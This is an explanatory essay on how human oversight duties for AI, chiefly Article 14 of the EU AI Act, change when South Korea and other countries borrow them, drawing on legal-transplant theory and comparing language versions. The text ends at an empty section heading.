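# What happens to human oversight requirements when they move between legal systems

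## What is a human oversight requirement, and what does it mean to transplant one?

A human oversight requirement is a legal duty to ensure that a person can supervise an AI system and intervene in what it does. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Legislatures in Asia, Latin America and the United States have since passed or debated broad AI laws, and several worked from the EU text. Copied provisions often keep the original wording more fully than they reproduce its effect.

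South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses that supply "high-impact AI", the Korean category closest to the EU's high-risk systems, to provide for human management and oversight of it. The clause is one line long, while the EU's article on human oversight has five paragraphs, but it appears in a list of duties familiar from the AI Act: a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, and documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) puts that list in the same row as the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

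Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes how the Ministry of Science and ICT changed the Act's effect after the vote, through its guidelines for applying it. The ministry worried about the burden on industry, so it narrowed the high-impact category to exclude most systems that keep a person in the decision. Hiring software, for instance, counts as high-impact only when the hiring is fully automated. The ministry also changed who owes the oversight duty and whom it protects. In Park's example, a developer's hiring software reaches an employer through a reseller, and the employer uses it to screen an applicant. Under the EU Act, the employer has oversight duties of its own, and the law protects the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the employer counts as a "user", whom the developer and the reseller must protect.

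Together, the two changes mean that a Korean employer whose recruiter approves every rejection the software proposes, without opening the files, may have no oversight duty. In the EU, that employer is close to the central case for oversight, because Article 14's clause on over-reliance singles out systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers.

Park writes as a participant, having advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later chaired a group that drafted amendments. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the better reading of the statute would cover employers after all. But until a court adopts that reading, businesses will rely on the guidelines.

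### Transplants and legal traditions

Comparative lawyers would call the Korean clause a legal transplant, a rule or legal concept that one legal system takes from another. Here the EU is the origin system and South Korea is the receiving system. A transplant can be a whole statute, a definition, a list of risky uses or a single phrase, and a legislature can borrow from several places at once. The Korean Act took its general structure from the EU, but Park traces the term "high-impact AI" to a Canadian bill, and the Act's safety duties for systems trained with the most computing power partly to a Californian one. Theorists of transplants have long disagreed about whether a rule is still the same rule after such a move.

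The receiving system's legal tradition also matters. Civil law is used in most of continental Europe and in South Korea, Japan and Brazil. Lawmakers there set out the law mainly in codes and statutes, and judges start from the text. Earlier judgments carry weight but usually do not bind them. Common law developed in England and spread to the United States, Australia, India and most of Canada. Judges there make law alongside the legislature, because lower courts must follow higher courts' precedents.

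For an oversight duty, the practical difference between civil and common law is who decides what open words such as "effectively" or "authority" mean. In South Korea, a ministry did much of this through guidelines within about a year of enactment. In a common law country, the meaning may stay unsettled until someone sues, and the court will then rule on one set of facts. The difference is one of degree, since civil law judges also read earlier judgments and common law regulators also publish guidance. The AI Act itself will apply directly in Ireland, a common law country, with no transplant involved.

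### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The idea behind Article 14 took shape over about three years. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find only the beginnings of it in the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy, such as a demand that people be able to retrace how a system reached a decision. The Commission's expert group then made human oversight one of several components of trustworthy AI, and accepted that heavier testing could make up for weaker oversight. The Commission's 2020 White Paper listed concrete forms of oversight. A person might approve each output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system and switch it off in real time. Designers might also build in limits at which the system hands the decision over. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

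The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems, which carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. These include systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of the article concerns the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. Only a small part concerns the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority.

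Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. This duty applies before any customer starts using the system. A system that acted faster than anyone could follow and offered no controls would presumably breach it, however careful the customer was.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Oversight is therefore meant to supplement a system that already works tolerably well, and providers are not supposed to use it to justify selling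 one that doesn't.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system when that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a second employee reviews certain cases. If the provider relies mainly on giving the deployer instructions, the quality of the oversight depends on the deployer.

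The abilities of the overseer are in paragraph 4. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people in charge of oversight can do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
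- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list, which leaves room for argument about how much of each ability a given system needs. Because the list describes abilities, Article 14 obliges the provider to make an override possible but does not oblige anyone to use it. Awareness of automation bias fits oddly with the other items because it is a state of mind, which a provider can hardly install as it would a button. Training material and on-screen warnings are the obvious ways to encourage that awareness, but whether they work has to be tested in experiments.

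Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft, noted that companies buy many of these systems precisely because they save money by deciding without a person. They found it unclear how such a product could also meet intensive demands for human supervision. The final wording does not resolve that problem, though its proportionality language gives providers a way to manage it.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 specifies how many people must check a system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law may waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do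 a person the most harm. Griesel and Matschak recount that in 2021 the Commission insisted that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum.

Even under the exception, a human must still be involved in some decisions. Article 26 bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings of past events.

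### The deployer's side

A well-designed system still needs somebody to watch it. The duty to appoint that person is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, not Article 14. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Authority is the hardest requirement to meet. A junior caseworker may understand a fraud-detection system well but lack the authority in practice to reverse its output, if doing so requires a supervisor's signature or counts against the caseworker's targets. A course can provide competence and training, but authority depends on how the organisation distributes power, and the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A court or regulator will have to decide how far that freedom goes.

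Deployers must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. This goes further than the stop button in Article 14, because it obliges the deployer to stop. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Without those logs, nobody could later check what information the overseer had. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with their existing rules on internal governance.

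### Seven elements of oversight

Taken apart, the two articles yield six separate things that a law on human oversight can require. Data protection law supplies a seventh.

| Element | What the law requires | Where it comes from | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Article 14(1) and (3) | Provider |
| Understanding | The overseer can grasp the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | Provider |
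| Alertness to over-reliance | The overseer can stay aware of automation bias | Article 14(4)(b) | Provider |
| Override | The overseer can disregard or reverse an output, or not use the system | Article 14(4)(d) | Provider |
| Stop | The overseer can bring the system to a safe halt; the deployer suspends a system that may present a risk | Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) | Provider and deployer |
| Competent overseer with authority | A person with competence, training, authority and support does the overseeing | Article 26(2) | Deployer |
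| Review on request | A human reconsiders a decision when the affected person asks | Data protection law | The organisation responsible for the decision |

Override and stop need separate rows because they are different powers, and a law could easily contain one without the other. Overriding concerns one output, as when a recruiter invites the applicant whom the software ranked last. Stopping concerns the running system, and matters more for a machine that acts continuously. The words "safe state" are important for such machines, since a self-driving car that cuts out in the fast lane has stopped but is not safe. The two-person check has no row of its own because it is a stricter form of the competent overseer requirement, for a single class of systems.

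Review on request comes instead from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to have a human intervene. The drafters of the AI Act knew this right well. According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group explicitly followed Article 22, and the White Paper included human review after the event among its forms of oversight. Yet Articles 14 and 26 of the Act give the affected person no right to demand such a review. Under these articles, the overseer works for the deployer and acts on the deployer's initiative.

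Practitioners tend to treat the two as one. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when they fit human oversight into their governance programmes. That is sensible practical advice, since the same staff may well do both jobs. But the difference is essential for tracing what a receiving system has borrowed, because a country can copy the right to human review without any rule on how to design the system, or copy the design rule without the right.

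### Who owes what to whom

In the EU, the provider of the same hiring software must build in controls and a way to halt it, and must supply information about it. The employer, as deployer, has duties about how it uses the software, and the main one is to put a capable person in charge of it. Applicants have something closer to entitlements. Under Article 26, the employer must tell them that they are subject to a high-risk system, and if the decision was fully automated, data protection law may let them ask for a human to review it.

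Each layer is weak without the others. A stop button is little use if nobody in the office has the authority to press it, and a well-trained overseer can do little with a system that doesn't show how it reached a score. Both problems also weaken the right to human review, because the reviewer is limited by whatever the provider and the deployer failed to do.

Who should carry a duty also depends on the kind of harm. Park distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something goes wrong. For systems that affect rights, such as hiring or credit, Park would put a human in the loop and give the duty to deployers, since they make the final decision. For systems that affect physical safety, Park prefers a human on the loop and would give the duty to developers, so that they can act in an emergency. Giving developers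 that duty is open to doubt, because the developer of a system that controls a water plant may be nowhere near the plant when it fails. Park makes much the same complaint about the Korean guidelines, which require developers to run checks and training for systems that other companies operate.

### The original does not yet apply

Providers and deployers were to comply with the EU's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise compliance.

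The Omnibus changed the reach of Articles 14 and 26 in several ways, but not their wording. Its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 shows no amendment.

For high-risk AI in regulated products, the Commission may now limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The power also covers Articles 17 to 25 but no later articles, so the Commission cannot use it to limit the deployer's duty to appoint a competent overseer. For AI in machines, however, Article 14 will no longer apply directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. This is a small transplant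 within a single legal system, and the two texts will be worth comparing once the second is written.

The general duty to train staff has weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires a competent overseer for high-risk systems, so the change mainly affects the people who work around the overseer.

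The exemption for older systems may matter more than any of this. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore be using hiring software in 2030 that has never been subject to Article 14 or Article 26. Software that its makers update constantly will not stay exempt for long, but the Omnibus does not settle when an ordinary update becomes a significant design change.

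The seventh element could also change. The Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, and these were still under negotiation when the Omnibus on AI took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Because of the delay, borrowed rules are taking effect before the original. South Korea's oversight duty has applied since January 2026, and Vietnam's AI law, which Park groups with the EU's as a regime that covers all sectors, since March. Enforcement in Korea is limited. The ministry has promised at least a year without fines, will investigate only serious cases such as loss of life, and can fine a business at most 30 million won (about $20,000). Even so, Korean companies must comply with a rule whose European model has produced no enforcement decisions or judgments to learn from. As for the Korean law's other two models,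 the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed the bill that inspired the safety duties, though a successor is now law. The ministry's guideline on impact assessments already provides for revision once the EU has issued a template, and Park asks why Seoul rushed to apply an unfinished law before the European one.

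## Can a legal rule keep its meaning when it moves?

Whether South Korea's borrowed oversight duty is the same rule that European companies will face depends partly on what a rule is. A legislature can easily copy a rule's wording. But if the rule also includes what judges, officials and companies understand the words to mean, copying it is far harder, and some comparative lawyers think it impossible. The argument goes back to 1974, when the legal historian Alan Watson and the comparative lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund separately began writing about legal "transplants". The idea soon became central to comparative law, as Graziadei recounts in a survey of the field, and essays denying that transplants were possible drew more attention to it.

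### Words and meanings

Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, rejected the common belief that a society's law grows out of that society. Over many centuries, European peoples borrowed private law, such as the rules on contracts and property, on a huge scale, above all from Rome. One set of rules on the property of married couples passed from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and then to other western states, though these societies had little in common. Watson's explanation is that lawyers need authority for what they propose, which a foreign code supplies and a newly invented rule does not. If this is right, borrowing is the main source of legal change, and a rule can take hold in a society without fitting it closely. Watson even thought it would be fairly easy to draft one basic code of private law for the western world.

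Most of this evidence comes from private law. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, cites William Ewald's work on the American Revolution, which broadly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law, where politics changed the rules directly. An oversight duty that regulators enforce is closer to public law, so Watson's history is weaker evidence about it than about a rule on the sale of goods. Teubner also objects that lawmakers usually turn to a foreign rule because of pressure from outside the law, which a theory based on lawyers' habits will miss.

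The most radical attack on Watson came from Pierre Legrand, who teaches law in Paris. *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese edition of his 1997 essay, starts from the premise that no rule exists without a meaning, so the meaning is part of the rule. The words settle some of that meaning. The rest, perhaps the larger part, comes from the people who interpret and apply them, whose language, schooling and legal training shape their assumptions. In Legrand's view, an English child is becoming a common lawyer long before thinking of law school. When a legislature copies a foreign provision, he argues, it imports only the words, and local readers give them their own meaning, so the original rule has not been transferred.

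Watson replied that he had argued from the beginning that a rule changes when it moves. He held that one society takes from another whatever people can easily write down, including rules, principles, institutions, concepts and even the structure of a law book, but not the spirit of the legal system. Watson thought that he and Legrand were largely talking at cross-purposes because they used "transplant" in different senses. Watson counted a copied rule as a transplant even if it then worked differently, while Legrand would count it as one only if it kept its meaning.

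Watson also attacked Legrand's reasoning. Legrand's example was that the German word for bread, *Brot*, does not mean the same as the French *pain*. Watson answered that bread does not mean the same to a poor housewife in a French village as to a rich businessman in Paris. Similarly, a ban on cocaine means one thing to a small dealer and another to the police on the same street. If every such difference created a separate rule, no country would have one common rule about anything. The EU would have the same problem, since the AI Act will apply in both Dublin and Paris, where lawyers have very different training.

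This is a good answer to the word "impossible", but it does not refute what Legrand noticed. A legislature that copies Article 14 presumably wants more than the words. Legrand also concedes that words settle part of their meaning on their own, which suggests that some clauses should keep their meaning better than others when they move. A duty to give a machine a control that stops it safely requires much the same work from an engineer in Seoul as from one in Stuttgart. But what it means to give the overseer "authority" depends on who may contradict whom in an office, and on what a court accepts as real rather than nominal power.

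### Kidneys and carburettors

Kahn-Freund's *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) proposed that legal rules lie on a scale of how easily they can move between systems. At one end, moving a rule is like moving a carburettor from one car to another. At the other, it is like transplanting a kidney, which the new body may reject. International rules on a shipowner's liability are near the carburettor end, and constitutional arrangements are near the kidney end.

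In the eighteenth century Montesquieu thought that one nation's laws could suit another only by a great coincidence, because climate, religion, trade, manners and the form of government had all shaped them. Kahn-Freund argued that industrialisation had since removed most of these differences, at least among developed countries. People in Manchester and Yokohama lived in similar blocks of flats and had similar accidents at work, so similar rules could serve both. He thought political differences had grown, however. Countries divided power differently between governments, legislatures and courts, and organised interests such as unions, employers and churches varied in their influence over the law. A lawmaker should therefore ask how closely a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that does not exist at home.

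Family law was hard to reconcile with Montesquieu's view that one nation's laws rarely suit another. Few subjects are closer to a people's religion and customs, yet England had recently taken even details of its divorce law from Australia and New Zealand. Ireland still banned divorce in its constitution, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. By contrast, the jury trials that French and German liberals imported from England in the nineteenth century did not last. They did not fit the way judges and advocates there shared power, and the legal profession hated them. Both countries eventually replaced them with mixed panels of judges and lay people, and hardly anyone objected.

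Kahn-Freund's most useful distinction for the study of oversight is between two kinds of labour law. Rules that protect individual workers transfer fairly well between countries, but rules on strikes and collective bargaining do not, because they distribute power among unions, employers and the state. Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 borrowed both kinds. Its rules on unions and strikes came largely from the United States, and Kahn-Freund expected them to fail. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974 but kept its protection against unfair dismissal.

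Even that protection was weaker than the German law it derived from, under which a worker who won could normally keep the job. A British worker could claim only capped compensation, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine that courts do not force parties to carry out an employment contract. British law had adopted the right without its strongest remedy, which Kahn-Freund called "dilution".

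The argument rests on examples, and some of them contradict it. Many continental countries successfully copied France's top administrative court, although courts are supposed to be among the hardest things to move. The argument can also become circular, because when a borrowed rule fails, someone can usually find an interest group that disliked it. A fair test would require identifying the powerful opponents before knowing what happened to the rule.

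### Good faith in Britain

Teubner agreed with Kahn-Freund that some rules move more easily than others, but thought that Kahn-Freund, writing during the Cold War, had overemphasized politics. Law can be tied just as closely to the economy, technology or medicine as to politics. Where the ties are close, a new rule disturbs both the law and the area of life it governs, and each then keeps disturbing the other. He called such a rule a "legal irritant" because "transplant" wrongly suggests that a rule stays the same when it moves.

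Good faith is one example. In 1994 Britain implemented an EU directive under which a term in a consumer contract is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. English judges had firmly resisted any general duty of good faith between contracting parties, and in 1992 the House of Lords had called such a duty in negotiations "unworkable in practice".

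In Germany, by contrast, judges and professors had spent most of a century building an elaborate body of law on the same phrase. They used it to add duties to a contract, such as duties to inform and cooperate, and to stop people from abusing their contractual rights. Courts could also rewrite a contract when events had overturned its basis. Teubner connects these duties to the German economy, in which companies relied on long-term relationships with their banks, suppliers and employees. These relationships required trust, and the good faith duties gave some protection to those who trusted. British companies had more short-term finance, weaker unions and stronger pressure to compete, so duties of cooperation would have had few such relationships to support.

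Teubner expected good faith to take on a new meaning in British law, rather than be accepted or rejected, the only outcomes the transplant metaphor allows. British judges would fit the phrase into their own way of reasoning, working from the facts of common relationships such as landlord and tenant, without a German-style system behind it. Companies would treat the decisions as a change in costs and incentives, and their response would produce new disputes for the judges. British good faith would end up mainly limiting what powerful companies could do to weaker parties, while German good faith would remain largely a duty to cooperate.

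Teubner thought British and German courts could even decide similar cases in opposite ways. In a 1983 case about defective seed, the seller relied on a clause limiting its liability, and the House of Lords counted the whole trade's long use of similar clauses against it. In Germany, business associations commonly draft such terms, and good faith applies to them in the same way as to terms written by a single company. A directive meant to bring the two laws closer could therefore create new differences.

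Teubner was writing only a few years after the directive took effect, so his account of its effects in Britain is mostly forecast. His theory is also better at showing where change will occur than at predicting its direction. For oversight requirements, the theory is a reason to study the workplace as well as the courts. An employer that must appoint an overseer may redesign the job, buy software that falls outside the rule, or pay someone to click "approve", and any of these could lead to litigation that the drafters did not foresee.

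Neither metaphor leaves much room for people who change a rule on purpose. In 2004 Máximo Langer, a scholar of criminal procedure, proposed translation as an alternative. A translator has to work with the vocabulary of the new language but may deliberately depart from the original. Langer studied how Germany, Italy, France and Argentina took up American plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. The four countries ended up with procedures that differed from the American one and from one another. In Germany, for instance, the defence often negotiates with the judge, who already plays the leading part in a German trial.

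Translation is a better metaphor for the Korean case than rejection or irritation. The ministry that narrowed the high-impact category through its guidelines knew what the European rule covered and decided to impose less of it on Korean industry. The metaphor is less helpful for changes nobody chose, such as a gradual shift in how courts or managers interpret a word.

### Which countries receive foreign law well?

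All these writers argue from selected cases. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, instead used data on 49 countries. They asked whether the effectiveness of a country's legal institutions, which they call "legality", is better explained by the legal family its law came from, such as English common law or French civil law, or by how the country first received that law.

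How a country received its law mattered more. Legal institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, adapted foreign law to local conditions, or imported law whose basic principles their people already knew. Countries that imported unfamiliar law without adapting it did worse, and this disadvantage is the "transplant effect" of the title.

The study compares whole legal systems, many of which arrived through conquest or colonisation, so it cannot show what will happen to one clause in an AI law. Countries that adapted foreign law carefully may also have had more capable lawyers and officials to begin with, which would explain part of the result. Still, the finding counts against reading Watson to mean that fit is unimportant, because a rule may survive on paper without a close fit and yet work badly. The finding also suggests that whether a country has civil or common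 law may matter less for an oversight duty than whether anyone there prepared for it.

### Why states borrow

Kahn-Freund listed three reasons for using foreign law: to unify the law internationally, to keep up with a social change that both countries share, and to bring about a change at home. The third is the riskiest, because the borrowed rule has to create the conditions it needs. AI laws tend to involve all three, since governments want their companies to be able to trade, they face similar technology, and they hope to change how companies use it.

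The size of the EU's market adds a further reason. The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules abroad. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out the five conditions of the theory:

- the EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it;
- the EU has the capacity to design its rules and enforce them;
- the rules are strict, so that a company that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too;
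- regulation does not greatly reduce demand for the product;
- making separate versions for different markets is impractical or too expensive.

Under these conditions, companies may follow EU rules worldwide without any other country requiring it. This is the *de facto* Brussels effect. These companies may then lobby other governments to adopt similar rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs. The *de jure* Brussels effect occurs when governments adopt EU-inspired laws, whether because of this lobbying or for any other reason.

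*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the theory to the draft AI Act. In its model, a company that has already built an EU-compliant product can sell it elsewhere or build a second version. Selling the EU version elsewhere earns what foreign customers will pay for it, minus the running costs of compliance. A second version may earn more per sale, but the company must pay to meet local rules separately and to maintain two products. The company will sell the EU version everywhere when that is more profitable. This is most likely when compliance requires changes early in development, because the two versions then have to be separate almost from the start.

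They forecast a de facto effect for parts of the Act. They thought it particularly likely for medical devices, plausible for software that manages workers, and unlikely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are mostly regional. They also expected some countries to pass EU-inspired laws, mainly because lawmakers would see the Act as a good blueprint, and thought China more likely to do so than the US federal government. They were less confident that lobbying would spread the rules, since they knew of only one EU scheme, on environmental management, that had spread that way.

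Their forecast for individual requirements covers data, risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not human oversight. The same reasoning suggests that trade could spread the provider's part of oversight, while the deployer's part would depend on each country's own law. A provider that has built an override and a stop control into its software has little reason to remove them for customers in Peru. But the deployer employs the competent overseer, so a hospital in Lima gains nothing from the training that a hospital in Lyon has paid for.

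Siegmann and Anderljung also give a reason not to infer too much about a law's effect from how many countries copy it. More than a dozen countries adopted laws modelled on the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, but the directive had led to little litigation even in Europe.

Almada expected the AI Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR. Almada calls some of the obstacles friction. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so its Act may not be stricter than other countries' laws, and a company that complied with it might still break those laws. Many countries also lack the experts needed to apply the rules on high-risk systems. Other obstacles involve active resistance. Companies that find the Act burdensome may lobby against copies of it, and governments that want to control their own technology policy may avoid following the EU on principle.

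The record so far is closer to Almada's expectations than to the EU's hopes. In a tally for the think tank CEPA, written after South Korea passed its law in December 2024, Anda Bologa found that Peru had enacted laws echoing the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen less restrictive approaches. Norway was incorporating the Act itself, but it adopts much EU law under a treaty, so this is poor evidence that other countries find the Act persuasive.

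The tally needs some correction because Canada's bill has lapsed and Vietnam now has a broad AI law. Bologa's list leaves out American states, although Almada names Colorado as an early sign of EU influence. South Korea could go in either column. Bologa treats its law as a lighter alternative, partly because it requires no inspections before launch, but its duties closely resemble the EU's. A legislature can reject the European framework and still take an oversight clause from it, so a count of whole frameworks will miss some borrowing.

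### What each theory predicts for an oversight duty

The theories disagree about what happens to the duty in Article 14 after its words are adopted in a foreign statute. Finding the same words there does not settle the dispute, since even Legrand accepts that words can move between legal systems. Each theory can be stated so that evidence could count against it.

| Theory | What should happen to a borrowed oversight duty | What would count against it |
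|---|---|---|
| Watson: borrowing needs no close fit | Very different societies adopt similar clauses and keep them, even where they fit badly | Legislatures mostly write their own clauses, or soon repeal borrowed ones that fit badly |
| Kahn-Freund: power decides | Review on request moves more easily than a duty to give overseers authority; powerful opponents get the clauses they dislike weakened | Authority duties survive intact despite strong opposition, while individual rights disappear |
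| Legrand: meaning stays behind | Courts and officials read the same words differently, even in countries with similar politics and industries | Courts in different traditions independently reach the same reading |
| Teubner: borrowed rules irritate | The duty sets off unplanned changes in workplaces and in the law, and these differ between countries | The duty has no effect, or the same effect as in the EU |
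| Langer: borrowing is translation | Differences from the original trace back to choices by drafters, ministries or judges | The important differences are ones that nobody chose |
| Berkowitz and colleagues: reception matters | The duty works better where a country adapts it or already knows its principles, whatever its legal tradition | Unprepared countries that copy the text do just as well |
| Brussels effect: the market spreads rules | Controls built for the EU appear in products sold elsewhere, even where no law requires them | Providers sell versions without the controls outside the EU |

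Watson could be right that oversight clauses spread easily, and Legrand could also be right that they mean something different in each place. Legrand and Kahn-Freund disagree more sharply. Suppose two countries with similar industries and politics both require an overseer with "authority", but one trains its judges in the civil law and the other in the common law. Kahn-Freund would expect the word to end up meaning much the same in both, and Legrand would not.

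Kahn-Freund's story about unfair dismissal also suggests that a right can lose its remedy when it moves to another legal system. A country might give people the right to have a human review a decision, but give the reviewer no power to change it. The applicant would get a review, just as the British worker got a hearing, but not the remedy that made the original right worth having.

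## Do the words mean the same in other languages and in international agreements?

Legrand argued that a rule loses part of its meaning when it is translated into another language. We can test this with the AI Act, which the EU published in 24 equally authentic language versions in July 2024. The table compares the European Commission's English text of Article 14 with the European Union's French, German, Spanish and Italian versions.

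| Language | Title | Key phrase in paragraph 1 | "Monitor" in paragraph 4 | What the title suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Human oversight | effectively overseen | monitor | Responsibility for another's work |
| French | *Contrôle humain* | *un contrôle effectif* | *surveiller* | Checking, sometimes control |
| German | *Menschliche Aufsicht* | *wirksam beaufsichtigt* | *überwachen* | Supervision as a duty |
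| Spanish | *Supervisión humana* | *vigilados de manera efectiva* | *vigilar* | Supervision |
| Italian | *Sorveglianza umana* | *efficacemente supervisionati* | *monitorare* | Watching |

German *Aufsicht* is close to English "oversight" but has a firmer legal meaning. Parents owe *Aufsicht* over their children, and if they neglect it, they may have to pay for damage a child does. French *contrôle* looks like "control" but more often means a check, as at a passport desk. French lawyers also use it for a court's review of an official decision. Italian *sorveglianza* suggests watching and only weakly implies that the watcher can change anything.

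The Spanish version uses a word for supervising in the title and a verb for watching in paragraph 1, and the Italian version reverses them. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this difference, and the translators probably treated the words as synonyms. Spanish officials seem to do the same. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, calls the duty *vigilancia humana* in its guide, although the title in the regulation is *supervisión humana*.

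The Spanish text loses one distinction that the English makes, between overseeing, which is the general duty, and monitoring, which is one of the abilities that serve it. Spanish uses *vigilar* for both, so someone who read no further than paragraph 1 could conclude that people need only be able to watch the system. Paragraph 4 rules this out because its list of abilities includes overriding and stopping the system, and the list is almost the same in all five languages. The list therefore matters more than the title, and a country that borrows only the title has to interpret it without the list.

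### Where the versions differ in substance

"Effectively" causes more difficulty than "oversight". French *effectif* and Spanish *efectivo* mainly mean real, as opposed to nominal. French has a separate word, *efficace*, for something that achieves its purpose. A reviewer who reads every file but misses most errors exercises a *contrôle* that is *effectif* but hardly *efficace*. The Italian text uses the equivalent adverb, *efficacemente*, and German *wirksam* also concerns results.

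The wording on the stop control differs too. In English and German, the system must come to a halt in a safe state, while in French and Spanish it must stop in a safe manner. The Italian phrase, "in conditions of safety", could mean either. If a robot arm slows down smoothly and stops with a heavy load hanging above a worker, it has arguably stopped in a safe manner, but it is not in a safe state.

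The clearest conflict is in paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, where the German version has the word *allein* ("solely") and the other four do not. Under the English version, a deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it, whereas under the German version, the deployer may not act *solely* on an unconfirmed match. For example, a stadium operator might lawfully compare faces in the crowd with a list of banned fans and get a match for a visitor who also looks familiar to a steward. Under the German wording, the operator could argue that the match and the steward's impression together are enough to eject the visitor without the two-person check.

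### How EU courts choose between versions

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with such conflicts since *Stauder v City of Ulm* in 1969. The European Community had offered cheap butter to people on welfare. The German text required a coupon with the buyer's name, while the French and Italian texts required only an "individualised" coupon. Stauder, a German recipient, objected to revealing his name to a shopkeeper. The Court held that no version could be read in isolation, looked at the scheme's purpose, and chose the less intrusive reading.

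In *Bouchereau* (1977), the European Court of Justice held that when the language versions of a law differ, judges must interpret the provision by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. In *CILFIT* (1982), it added that EU law has its own terminology, so a legal concept need not mean the same in EU law as in national law. A French judge therefore cannot assume that *contrôle* in an EU law has the meaning it has in French administrative law.

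Under this method, *allein* would probably be disregarded. The two-person check is meant to protect people from false matches, and a weak second clue does little to reduce that risk. The general scheme also supports this reading. Article 26 prohibits certain police decisions based "solely" on a system's output, so the drafters knew how to include the word when they wanted it. The method also favours the more demanding sense of "effectively", since the aim of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks, which a real but useless check would not do.

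The EU's court in Luxembourg can reconcile the 24 language versions, but only once a lawsuit reaches it. Until then, most German companies will presumably read the German text. When another legal system borrows a rule, nobody reconciles the versions. A judge in Seoul has no duty to compare the Korean Act with the English text of Article 14, and no court above both legal systems could correct a misreading.

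### Korean, Chinese and Portuguese terms

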